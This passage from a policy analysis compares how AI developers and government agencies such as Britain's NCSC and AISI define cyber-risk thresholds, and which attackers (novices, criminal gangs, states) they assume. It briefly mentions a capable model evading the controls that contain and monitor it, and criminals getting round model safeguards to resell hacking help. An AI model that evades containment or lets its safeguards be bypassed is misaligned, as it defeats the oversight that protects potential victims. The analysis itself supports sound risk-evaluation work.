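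The warning-time argument is therefore weak for common cybercrime and strongest for difficult attacks on well-defended systems, where experts might show a developer what a model can do months before novices could. It also matters less for a developer whose threshold doesn't mention an attacker, because a model can cross that threshold before any novice succeeds.

### The objection that states gain little

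The main objection to naming state-level attackers is that they already have the skill. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further and argues that AI could make the best hackers worse. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that AI makes attackers more efficient, so they can do more with less, and faster, but doesn't necessarily make them more effective at reliably getting into a system, making it do what they want, and avoiding detection.

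He argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. Models reproduce patterns from their training data, but advanced operations need original, cunning methods that defenders have not seen. He says AI helps most with finding flaws and less at each later step, from writing the code that exploits a flaw to controlling the system and producing the intended effect. Models also make unpredictable errors. He concludes that for advanced groups, the loss of effectiveness from automation probably outweighs the limited gain in efficiency.

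Maschmeyer supports this with recent cases. Xbow, an AI system, topped a leaderboard of the world's best hackers in June 2025 after submitting nearly 1,000 flaws, but a researcher who examined its record found many were fairly basic. In the Chinese campaign, the AI relied almost entirely on publicly available tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognise, and most of the attacks failed. The AI also sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret.

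The reply first separates throughput uplift from capability uplift. What Maschmeyer calls efficiency is close to throughput uplift, and he accepts that AI provides it. His evidence is that states have gained little capability uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly judged that the models of early 2025 mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. But a state that already has dangerous abilities can do more harm by using them more often.

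An increase in the number of attacks can outweigh a fall in their quality. Suppose a state unit makes 10 attempts a year and half succeed. With AI it makes 30 attempts, but they are cruder and only 30% succeed. Its successful attacks still rise from five to nine a year. The number of successes rises whenever attempts grow by a larger factor than the success rate falls.

This reply is weaker when the attacker needs to reach one particular target. A government that wants the plans of a single weapon gains nothing from nine successes elsewhere, and a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders or expose a valuable tool. Maschmeyer argues that the Chinese campaign would probably have failed against any one high-value target. Throughput matters more when the attacker can benefit from many different victims, as in stealing commercial secrets across an industry or gaining access to many utilities in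 case of war.

A skilled group can also use AI selectively, letting a model search for flaws and sort stolen documents while its own people handle the steps that require stealth. If the group finds that automation makes an operation worse, it can stop automating it. Maschmeyer predicts that AI will cause a lasting loss of effectiveness, but that would happen only if the best hackers kept using it badly.

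The claim that AI is poor at deception is also open to doubt. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, the model succeeded at 40% of tasks in avoiding detection or hiding the attacker's identity, but only about 6% of tasks in exploiting flaws. This is nearly the reverse of what Maschmeyer's theory predicts. The researchers suggest the model did better at the stealth tasks because they depended less on long sequences of exact commands. But the exercises were artificial, and a live defender might have caught the model.

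Both sides also rely on evidence from older models. In April 2026, the month Maschmeyer's essay appeared, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Maschmeyer bases his prediction on limits he considers intrinsic to language models, and accepts that a different kind of AI could overturn it. A language model that could reliably develop original attacks on hardened targets would also undermine his prediction.

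The objection also leaves out differences in skill between states. Only a few governments have elite hacking units, and many others have money, patience and legal protection but not enough specialists. A model could make up for that shortage and make those governments more capable attackers. Anthropic's biological threshold covers a similar case, in which a model lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A hacking threshold could use the same test, with elite hackers in place of scientists. Whether a developer could keep its model away from such a government is a separate question, about safeguards.

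The strongest states can already carry out most kinds of attack, so a threshold for them would have to measure cost or speed. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a method that resembles the measurement of inflation. Just as economists follow the price of a fixed basket of goods, evaluators could follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, measuring how much time and expertise each difficult stage requires with and without the model. If the cost of a typical espionage operation fell to a tenth, this method would detect the change even if no attacker had learned anything new. Microsoft's critical level would capture the change only if the expert's strategies were also new.

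## Definitions that name mid-level attackers or no attacker at all

Most of the largest developers have written cyber thresholds that specify either a moderately skilled user, between novice and expert, or no user at all. Amazon specified such a user. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic described only what a model can do or what harm would follow.

### The thresholds and their dates

The texts differ in age. Amazon published its framework for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon were still applying it to a new model in January 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. After early tests suggested that its Astra model might have reached the highest cyber level, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind's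 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

The table gives Meta's and Anthropic's wording as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026. Anthropic has since moved hacking out of its main safety policy. Meta's newer framework separates high-skill from low-skill attackers in its threat scenarios.

| Developer | User named | What the model must do or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Enable that person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
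| OpenAI (High) | None | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI (Critical) | None | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
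| Google DeepMind | None | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | None | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through scams |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | None | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |

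Because of these differences in wording, a model that ran whole attacks using only known flaws could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Amazon's threshold, which requires new vulnerabilities. OpenAI may release a High model once it has strong enough safeguards, but it must stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI does name an attacker in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. That document repeats the High wording almost exactly but specifies uplift "to small organizations". It repeats the Critical wording without naming a user. OpenAI does not explain the addition, but the two documents cover different harms. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* starts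 at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which a small organisation could more plausibly cause.

### How the amateur and the operator disappeared

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) had two cyber levels. One covered a model capable of "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as disrupting national infrastructure. The company reasoned that these attacks required expertise at every stage, and that better models could help amateurs past the difficult steps. The other level covered fully automated, opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. People with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, so the company's concern was that automation would make them cheaper and more numerous.

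Nine months later, Google DeepMind (2025) removed the amateur attacker from its definition. The new level covered help that cut the overall cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The accompanying explanation described "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could attack governments, critical businesses and infrastructure more often because each attack cost them less.

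This change reversed which attackers counted. A group that used to spend $1 million on an attack and could now carry it out for $100,000 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The new test, like Magic's tenfold figure, did not fit amateurs because they had no earlier cost to compare.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind also removed the tenfold figure and replaced both cyber levels with the single one it uses now. The April 2026 edition kept that level's wording and recommended stronger protection against theft of the model.

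Google DeepMind gave general reasons for the changes. In the second edition, it said it had updated its thresholds and "underlying threat models". In its announcement of the third, it wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance. This focus on critical threats could explain why it dropped the level for opportunistic attacks, most of which do limited damage. It doesn't explain why the definitions no longer mention amateurs, because someone who disrupts national infrastructure is a critical threat whatever their training.

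The 2026 edition also introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind applies it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from AI research and misaligned models, but so far not to hacking. Many small attacks by amateurs would therefore count only if Google DeepMind added their damage together and judged the total severe.

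OpenAI's 2023 test, which Jackson and colleagues noted, required a model to more than double an operator's productivity. Operators already carry out hacking tasks, so the test measured how much more work a model helped people with some skill get done. OpenAI removed this test from its 2025 framework. The High level still covers throughput with the phrase "bottlenecks to scaling", but it doesn't specify a number or a user.

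OpenAI does not mention operators in its explanations for the new edition. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. A productivity measure would not suit that aim, because timing professional hackers with and without each new model would be slow and expensive.

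OpenAI still measures speed in other fields. A model reaches its Critical level for AI self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI can observe how quickly its own researchers work, but it has no similar record for criminals or government hackers.

### The argument for the middle

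Amazon doesn't explain why it chose a moderately skilled user, but the security company CrowdStrike offers a possible reason. It judges that moderately resourced attackers are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI, Jiwon Lim reports in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. CrowdStrike was referring to groups that want money or disruption. Lim's examples are the criminal group Akira, which has attacked more than 250 organisations, and North Korea.

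The reasoning is that imperfect AI most helps attackers who are skilled enough to check its output but lack the capacity to do all the work unaided. Novices often lack the skill to check it. Lim notes that two families of AI-assisted ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, had the same encryption flaws because both drew on templates from a criminal chatbot. A competent programmer might have caught the flaws.

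Elite groups don't meet the second condition because they already have the people and tools. Lim cites malware from the Russian group APT28 that used AI to gather intelligence. CrowdStrike did not find that the AI made the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. A mid-level group can correct the model's errors and has many tasks it previously lacked the staff to do. Lim expects the gap between mid-level and elite groups to narrow.

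A threshold for mid-level users is also easier to test with uplift studies, which Amazon lists among its methods, because a company can recruit people with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking far more easily than anyone resembling a state hacker. The threshold should also give an earlier warning than a novice test of the same task, for the same reason an expert test would.

But Amazon and CrowdStrike describe different attackers. Amazon's user is an individual with moderate skill, who would be around OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale. CrowdStrike's attackers are organisations with moderate resources, including North Korea, a state whose hackers may be highly skilled. CrowdStrike's judgement therefore supports paying attention to mid-level attackers, but it doesn't show that a threshold should refer to an undergraduate. A definition closer to CrowdStrike's evidence would describe a small criminal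 team with working skills and a limited budget.

The argument also depends on models making mistakes that users must catch. As models make fewer mistakes, the ability to check their work matters less, and novices begin to benefit as much as skilled users. The rapid gains that Sperisen and colleagues found among novices suggest this is already happening for some tasks. The argument about capacity should last longer, since a group with more targets than staff can use extra labour however reliable the model is.

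CrowdStrike may also see some attackers better than others, because a company that follows named groups over years will learn much more about Akira than about a teenager who makes one successful attack and stops. And the group that benefits most from AI doesn't necessarily do the most additional harm, since a government that gains only a little could cause more damage than a gang that doubles its income.

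### The argument for naming nobody

A developer can avoid these disputes by defining the hazard by what the model can do, without specifying an attacker. The developer can then test the model alone, giving it a set of targets and recording whether the model breaks in. This avoids having to recruit participants or guess what a foreign intelligence agency could already do. The Forum points out that such automated tests are easier to run at scale and to repeat across models, although tests led by people adapt better and catch more subtle problems. Measurability is one of OpenAI's conditions for a "tracked" category, the kind of risk for which it sets thresholds.

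An actor-neutral definition also stays valid when the attackers change. A threshold written for lone amateurs would need revision if gangs became a model's main users, or if a government began hiring those gangs. A developer cannot know in advance who will obtain a model, particularly if someone steals it, and almost anyone could do harm with a model that can break into hardened systems by itself.

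There may also be no human attacker. OpenAI warns that a High model that can act independently for long periods could get around the controls that contain and monitor it. When OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it applied its strictest isolation rules to its own research with the model. OpenAI's wording covers a model that attacks systems on its own initiative, whereas a threshold that required a low-skilled or expert user would not clearly do so.

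Google DeepMind's approach has another advantage, because expected harm can in principle include everyone. Suppose that a company sets its limit at $10 billion of extra damage a year, and that a model would add the following (the figures are invented):

| Attackers | Extra successful attacks | Average damage | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200,000 | $20,000 | $4 billion |
| Criminal gangs | 4,000 | $1 million | $4 billion |
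| States | 4 | $1 billion | $4 billion |

If the company set a separate $10 billion threshold for each of the three kinds of attacker, the model would fall well below all of them and the company would not act. The model would exceed a single $10 billion threshold for total harm, because the total is $12 billion.

However, testing the model alone cannproduce the numbers in this table. To estimate them, the company would need to know how many people in each group would attack, how often they would succeed without AI, and whom they would target. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify an attacker, but an evaluator has to consider every group of attackers to apply it. Being testable on the model alone is mainly an advantage of definitions that describe an ability, like OpenAI's and Meta's.

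### The attacker these definitions still assume

Even a definition of an ability depends on assumptions about who is attacking. Whether a target counts as "hardened", for example, depends on the attacker. A company network that stops a gang using familiar tools may fall to a government team that knows of an unpublished flaw. An evaluator who chooses a test network therefore also chooses the class of attacker that the model must match. OpenAI asks for "reasonably" hardened targets at the High level but does not say how strong their defences should be.

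Companies are more explicit about attackers when they describe their own defences. Google DeepMind recommends protecting a model that reaches its cyber threshold against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". It notes that well-resourced states might also want such a model, but judges that stronger protection would hinder innovation too much to be justified, partly because defenders could use AI to adapt after a theft. A cyber threshold could likewise specify which attackers its targets should be able to withstand.

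The phrase "without human intervention" in OpenAI's Critical level also implies a user. Somebody must still choose the aim, pay for the computing and connect the model to its tools, but that person needs no hacking skill once the attack begins. The level effectively describes a novice with a very capable model, so it shares a weakness of the novice test: models may help experts before they reach it. A model that needs three hints from a professional during an attack would not meet this definition, but a state unit could supply those hints in minutes.

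OpenAI's High level could cover this case, because it includes any removal of bottlenecks and gives automation only as an example. But different attackers have different bottlenecks. Writing reliable malware might be the main obstacle for a small gang but routine for an intelligence agency. The agency may instead be held up by analysing what it steals, so the same model could remove the gang's bottleneck but not the agency's. OpenAI partly settled whose bottlenecks it meant, at least for legal purposes, by adding "small organizations" to its legal document.

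Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe scale" harm from hacking and does not explain whether many small losses can add up to it. If they can, novices may matter most because there are so many of them. If the harm must come from one event, evaluators will look for attackers who could disrupt a power grid or a national payment system. Evaluators have to choose between these readings before deciding which tests to run.

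Every definition also needs a baseline for what attackers can already do without the model. In July 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a scale that Anthropic had drafted for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic illustrated it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it now gives them nothing new, because ordinary scanning tools can do the same. The model's output is identical in both cases, so a test that records only whether the model succeeds would give the same result for both.

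When OpenAI chooses which risks to track, it uses older tools, such as those available in 2021, as a baseline and asks whether they already made an outcome possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost." It therefore considers the attacker at this stage, before it writes a threshold that doesn't mention one.

Google DeepMind's threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, so the harm attributed to a new model doesn't shrink as earlier models become normal. When the company decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold, it also considers what rival models can do and how well their developers have protected them. A model that adds severe harm compared with a world without generative AI could therefore add very little to the harm that rival models already make possible.

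Meta's 2025 definition is the most specific. It describes an automated attack on a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication. Its comparison with black-market prices also gives evaluators a baseline for attackers who might otherwise hire criminals. That baseline would be little help in assessing the hazard from a government with its own hacking unit, which doesn't need to buy the service.

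## What government bodies say, and why their answers differ from developers'

Most developers' cyber thresholds name no attacker, or one with modest skills. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that leads the country's cyber defence, is more specific. Since January 2024 it has published forecasts of how AI will change cyberattacks, which assess different classes of attacker separately. It expects novices to improve a lot from a low starting point, and the most capable states to achieve the most with AI.

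### Expected gains in 2024, stage by stage

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covers the following two years. It sorts attackers into three classes, roughly state-level, mid-level and novice, and rates how much AI would help each class at five stages of an attack. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "no uplift", "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

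| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, political "hacktivists" | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Novices |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Novices |
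| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) | States or novices |
| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift | States and mid-level attackers |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift | Equal |

AI helps novices more than states at the two stages that get an attacker into a system. Once inside, novices get no help from AI in moving from one machine to another, while skilled and state attackers get a little. The NCSC therefore expected novices to break into more devices and accounts, and thought this extra access would probably add to the ransomware threat.

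The words "from low base" matter because a novice can gain more than a government team and still be far less capable. NCSC does not say whether its ratings compare gains as ratios, in percentage points or more loosely. It also counts efficiency gains as "capability uplift", so the ratings mix capability uplift with throughput uplift.

The row on malware is the hardest to interpret. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, a "realistic possibility" means a chance of about 40–50%. If that possibility came true, states would gain more than novices at this stage, and otherwise novices would gain more. In the accompanying text, NCSC predicts that any limited gains in developing malware and exploits would very probably go only to attackers who were already capable, yet in the table it rates novices higher than the skilled middle group. Both could be right if novices buy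 their tools. NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, so a novice could get better malware without being able to develop it. NCSC does not give this explanation for the rating.

The middle class of attackers gains least from AI in NCSC's table. It never gains more than the top states, and gains more than novices only in moving through a network. This is nearly the opposite of CrowdStrike's later judgement that moderately resourced attackers benefit most. The two judgements don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different years and different models, and NCSC's middle class includes capable states as well as gangs. But they show how much a ranking can depend on where an analyst draws the lines between classes.

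Although novices lead at two stages, NCSC judged that highly capable states were "almost certainly best placed" to use AI in advanced operations. It reasoned that advanced uses required money, expertise in both AI and hacking, and good training data. For example, a model could produce malware that evades security filters only if trained on high-quality examples of attack code, and some states might have large enough collections. NCSC also assumed no breakthrough in AI during the two years, and warned that one could change its conclusions about malware and zero-days.

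### The 2025 judgement about states

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, says that in the near term only highly capable states with enough investment, training data and expertise would be able to "harness the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations". Most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the report, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

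This sentence describes the most each kind of attacker could achieve, not how much each would gain from AI. A state could reach the highest level of AI-assisted hacking while improving only slightly on its earlier ability. NCSC still expected AI to uplift novices "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

In 2024 NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception, where novices gained most, but by 2025 it expected the most significant development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. It expected AI to help attackers in general exploit flaws that software makers had already disclosed, and to increase attacks on unpatched systems. For zero-days, it expected the gains to go to skilled attackers who could adapt existing models or build "sovereign" AI systems. The kind of flaw an evaluator tests for therefore affects which attackers appear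 to benefit.

NCSC described how novices would gain indirectly. Skilled criminals would get round the safeguards on AI models, or on commercial AI tools for testing security, and sell the resulting service to novices. A developer that measures only what a novice can do with its model directly would miss this. The novice might fail every time because the model refuses, while one skilled criminal defeats the safeguards and resells the model's help to thousands of novices. A threshold based on novices would have to cover what they can buy from others who have access to the model.

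The judgement about states also depended on NCSC's forecast that it was unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. Skilled people would therefore still have to take part. If that is right, novices cannot mount advanced attacks. A model that could run such an attack alone would remove the need for skilled people.

### Routine use by 2028

NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026 and, the same month, an assessment titled *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. The review's main judgement about governments is that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by 2028 (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*). NCSC rates this as highly likely, meaning an 80–90% chance. It considers China the state best placed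 to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thinks China very probably intends to.

NCSC had already seen states using AI. According to HSToday, its October 2025 review described groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using language models to study targets, deceive people, process stolen data, look for flaws and avoid detection. The 2026 forecast adds that such use will become routine.

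NCSC is also almost certain that AI will act as a "force multiplier". The phrase suits attackers who already have some capability, and other parts of the review describe the same kind of gain. Its chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts greater speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what attackers want. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Burrows, 2026) reports that NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. This is mostly throughput uplift. OpenAI's High threshold could cover it, but Microsoft's critical level for experts would not, since that level requires new strategies.

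Microsoft's requirement of a hardened target also would not fit the attacks NCSC describes. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the review found even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have patches. Developers tend to associate skilled attackers with zero-days and well-protected networks, but a hostile government would also value a model that quickly found unpatched systems.

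NCSC expects non-state attackers to benefit too. It thinks attackers will very probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, and ransomware is mainly a criminal business. These are forecasts, and Martin notes that experts have not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI is helping to uncover.

### Grading tasks by human skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sorts its hacking tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, defines each level by the skill and experience a person would need to complete the task. An apprentice task typically requires less than a year of experience, and an expert task more than ten years. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer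 than 9% of apprentice tasks. By 2025 they completed about half, and AISI had tested the first model to complete any expert task. AISI used the same four levels when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

In these levels, "expert" refers to the human skill a model can match, not the skill of the person using it. A model that completes an expert task might let a novice do something that used to take ten years of experience, or it might save an expert a day's work. AISI would have to give the model to people of different skill levels to find out which. The levels therefore belong with actor-neutral definitions, although they are based on human skill.

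AISI also measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the longest ones that models can complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. This progress gives some reason to doubt NCSC's 2025 forecast that advanced attacks would still need skilled people until 2027, but doesn't refute it, because a long task in a test may still be much simpler than an advanced attack on a defended network.

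To approximate a real attack more closely, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which a model must complete a whole sequence of steps by itself. AISI explains that the sequences begin when an attacker first gains access to the network. They therefore leave out the earlier work of studying a target and deceiving its staff, where NCSC, in its 2024 table, most clearly judged that AI helps novices more than states. The ranges also lack some of the security of real networks. AISI and NCSC could disagree about who benefits simply because they examine different parts of an attack.

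AISI commissioned the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues to study users as well as models. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and found only limited evidence that novices gained more than technically trained participants. Its stated purpose was to address a gap in knowledge about how the risks are distributed among attackers, particularly those below the level of expert researchers. The choice of less skilled participants reflected that gap and does not show that AISI considered novices the most dangerous group. One of the trial's recommendations nevertheless resembles the novice test, advising AI companies to avoid enabling "new would-be attackers" while they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities.

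Other British authorities also measure models against human skill. In May 2026 the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, which oversee the financial system, said that current models could already do more than a "skilled practitioner", and do it faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. They warned about malicious use but did not say who the users would be.

### American, European and allied wording

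US President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a class of powerful models that could pose a serious risk to security. One example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for "non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hacking example was a model that enabled powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets, and it did not specify who would use the model.

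The same difference appeared in the order's reporting rules. Companies had to report any tests of whether a model made it easier for "non-state actors" to obtain biological weapons, and any tests of its ability to discover software flaws and develop exploits, whoever might use them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Another part of the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. The order therefore covered foreign attackers in its provisions on access to computing power, but left them out of its definition of a dangerous model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic similarly name state attackers in their plans for preventing theft, but not in their cyber thresholds.

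The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to evaluate AI capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but didn't specify an attacker for any of them. The department also asked the center to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries. That assessment concerns what foreign models can do and whether they are safe to adopt, not how much a model would help a foreign government's hackers.

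The European Union has moved towards covering both unskilled and skilled attackers. The explanatory text of its 2024 AI Act mentions lower barriers to entry for CBRN risks, but for hacking it refers only to the ways a model could help someone find, exploit or use vulnerabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act, came out in July 2025. For both CBRN and hacking, it covers models that significantly lower barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they can achieve.

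| Text | CBRN weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Makes weapons much easier for non-experts | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws; no user named |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Lowers barriers to entry | Helps with finding, exploiting or using flaws; no user named |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Lowers barriers for malicious actors or increases their impact | Lowers barriers for malicious actors or increases their impact |

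Lower barriers matter most to novices and mid-level attackers, while greater impact could include attacks by a state that was already capable. But the code doesn't specify how large either change must be. Companies set their own risk levels, mainly by what a model can do, so each must still decide which attackers to consider. The code does require companies to state which attackers their security against theft should withstand, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state.

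In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, jointly warned that AI was months away from transforming cyberattack and defence. They said AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. Like the EU's code, their warning covers weak and strong attackers without naming either. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could catch up with American AI, but the agencies' statement mentions none of those countries.

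### Different questions

A developer has to decide whether to release a particular model and with what safeguards. The NCSC, by contrast, says its assessments are meant to inform policy and improve British cyber security, and it addresses them to organisations that might be attacked, from government departments to sole traders. It forecasts what attackers will do with all the AI they can get, including open models, tools sold by criminals and systems that states build for themselves. It does not set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous. A state's own AI could cause a large part of the increase the NCSC expects, and no developer's threshold would affect it.

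NCSC does not give this as the reason its answer differs from developers', but the other official texts support the inference. When officials had to identify dangerous models, as in the 2023 order, they wrote much as developers do, specifying non-experts for biological weapons but no particular kind of attacker for hacking. AISI, which tests models before and after release, grades what a model can do without specifying who is using it, much as OpenAI does. A document's purpose seems to predict its wording better than whether a government or a company wrote it.

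NCSC's responsibilities also give it reason to consider the whole range of attackers. POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes NCSC as leading the country's defence against states, criminals, hacktivists and insiders. NCSC would be failing at part of its job if it ignored any of these groups, whereas a company can choose one kind of attacker for its threshold and rely on other policies to deal with the rest.

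In April 2026 Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, said that most of the nationally significant threats the agency handles come directly from states, although ransomware remains the most common threat to most firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Horne said hostile states are involved in about 75% of attacks on infrastructure.

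NCSC's caseload probably influences its emphasis. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. A novice's theft from a small shop is unlikely to be among those 80. If AI enabled thousands more novices to commit such thefts, the total damage could be large while the list of the most serious cases hardly changed. NCSC's experience is therefore better evidence about who causes severe incidents now than about which group of attackers will grow fastest.

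### Secret evidence and its limits

The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It doesn't say how much the intelligence influences its conclusions about states, but it probably helps. Outsiders mostly have to guess what a state could do before AI, while an intelligence agency may know what tools a foreign hacking unit has and where it is short of people. That knowledge would give the agency a better baseline for judging uplift, though its estimate could still be wrong.

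Readers cannot check the classified part of a government assessment. When NCSC said there was a realistic possibility that some states had enough malware to train a specialised model, it did not say which states or how it knew. A company could hardly turn that judgement into a test of its own model, but it might use it to choose which attackers to imitate in an exercise.

Developers have evidence that NCSC lacks, and each can miss attackers the other sees. Developers can inspect what people ask their models to do, which is how Anthropic could estimate the AI's share of the work in the Chinese campaign. Their records show skilled and unskilled users of their own services, but not what a state does with an open model on its own computers. An agency that monitors foreign hackers may see the resulting attack but be unable to tell which model helped, or whether any did.

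Access to intelligence cannot fully explain why some government bodies name states as attackers. The Five Eyes agencies include some of the best-informed intelligence services in the world, but their joint statement named no class of attacker. They wrote it for executives, and advised them to install patches sooner, replace unsupported systems, control access and prepare for incidents. The agencies don't explain why they left this out, but naming an attacker would have changed the advice little, because executives should take these steps whether the intruder is a teenager or a foreign government.

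### What each body can do about an attacker

A developer can refuse requests, close accounts or delay a release. These measures hold back novices far more than states, so developers have a practical reason to think about novices first. Developers do not generally give this as the reason for their thresholds, so it is an inference.

NCSC cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Commenting on British cyber strategy as a whole in response to NCSC's 2025 review, RUSI researcher Joseph Jarnecki referred to its "limited mandate" of issuing technical guidance (Jarnecki, 2025). But NCSC belongs to a government that can respond to other states. Britain and the EU publicly blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Publicly blaming a state can prepare the way for sanctions or diplomatic pressure, but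 a software company gains no such power by naming that state in a threshold.

Governments can also influence models before release, mostly through other bodies. ARY News reports in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models. AISI says that it tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and then works with organisations such as NCSC, which advise businesses. This division of labour is one of the few reasons the bodies themselves give for their differences, and it explains why one part of the British government publishes test scores while another writes about China and Russia.

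### What each body can measure

AISI can test successive models on the same set of tasks and compare their results. It can also pay for a trial with novices, but it cannot run one with state hackers, so any body that relies on experiments will learn more about unskilled and moderately skilled attackers than about states. This probably contributes to the focus on lower-skilled people in trials, although the stated reason for the RAND trial was the gap in knowledge.

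NCSC can count incidents and study how attackers got in, but it cannot rerun the same year without AI. If attacks on unpatched systems doubled, some of the increase might come from AI and some from a new war, a new criminal group or better reporting, and NCSC's experts would have to judge how much each contributed. Expert judgement can cover attackers whom no one can test, such as states, but it does not produce a number that a developer can compare with a model's score.

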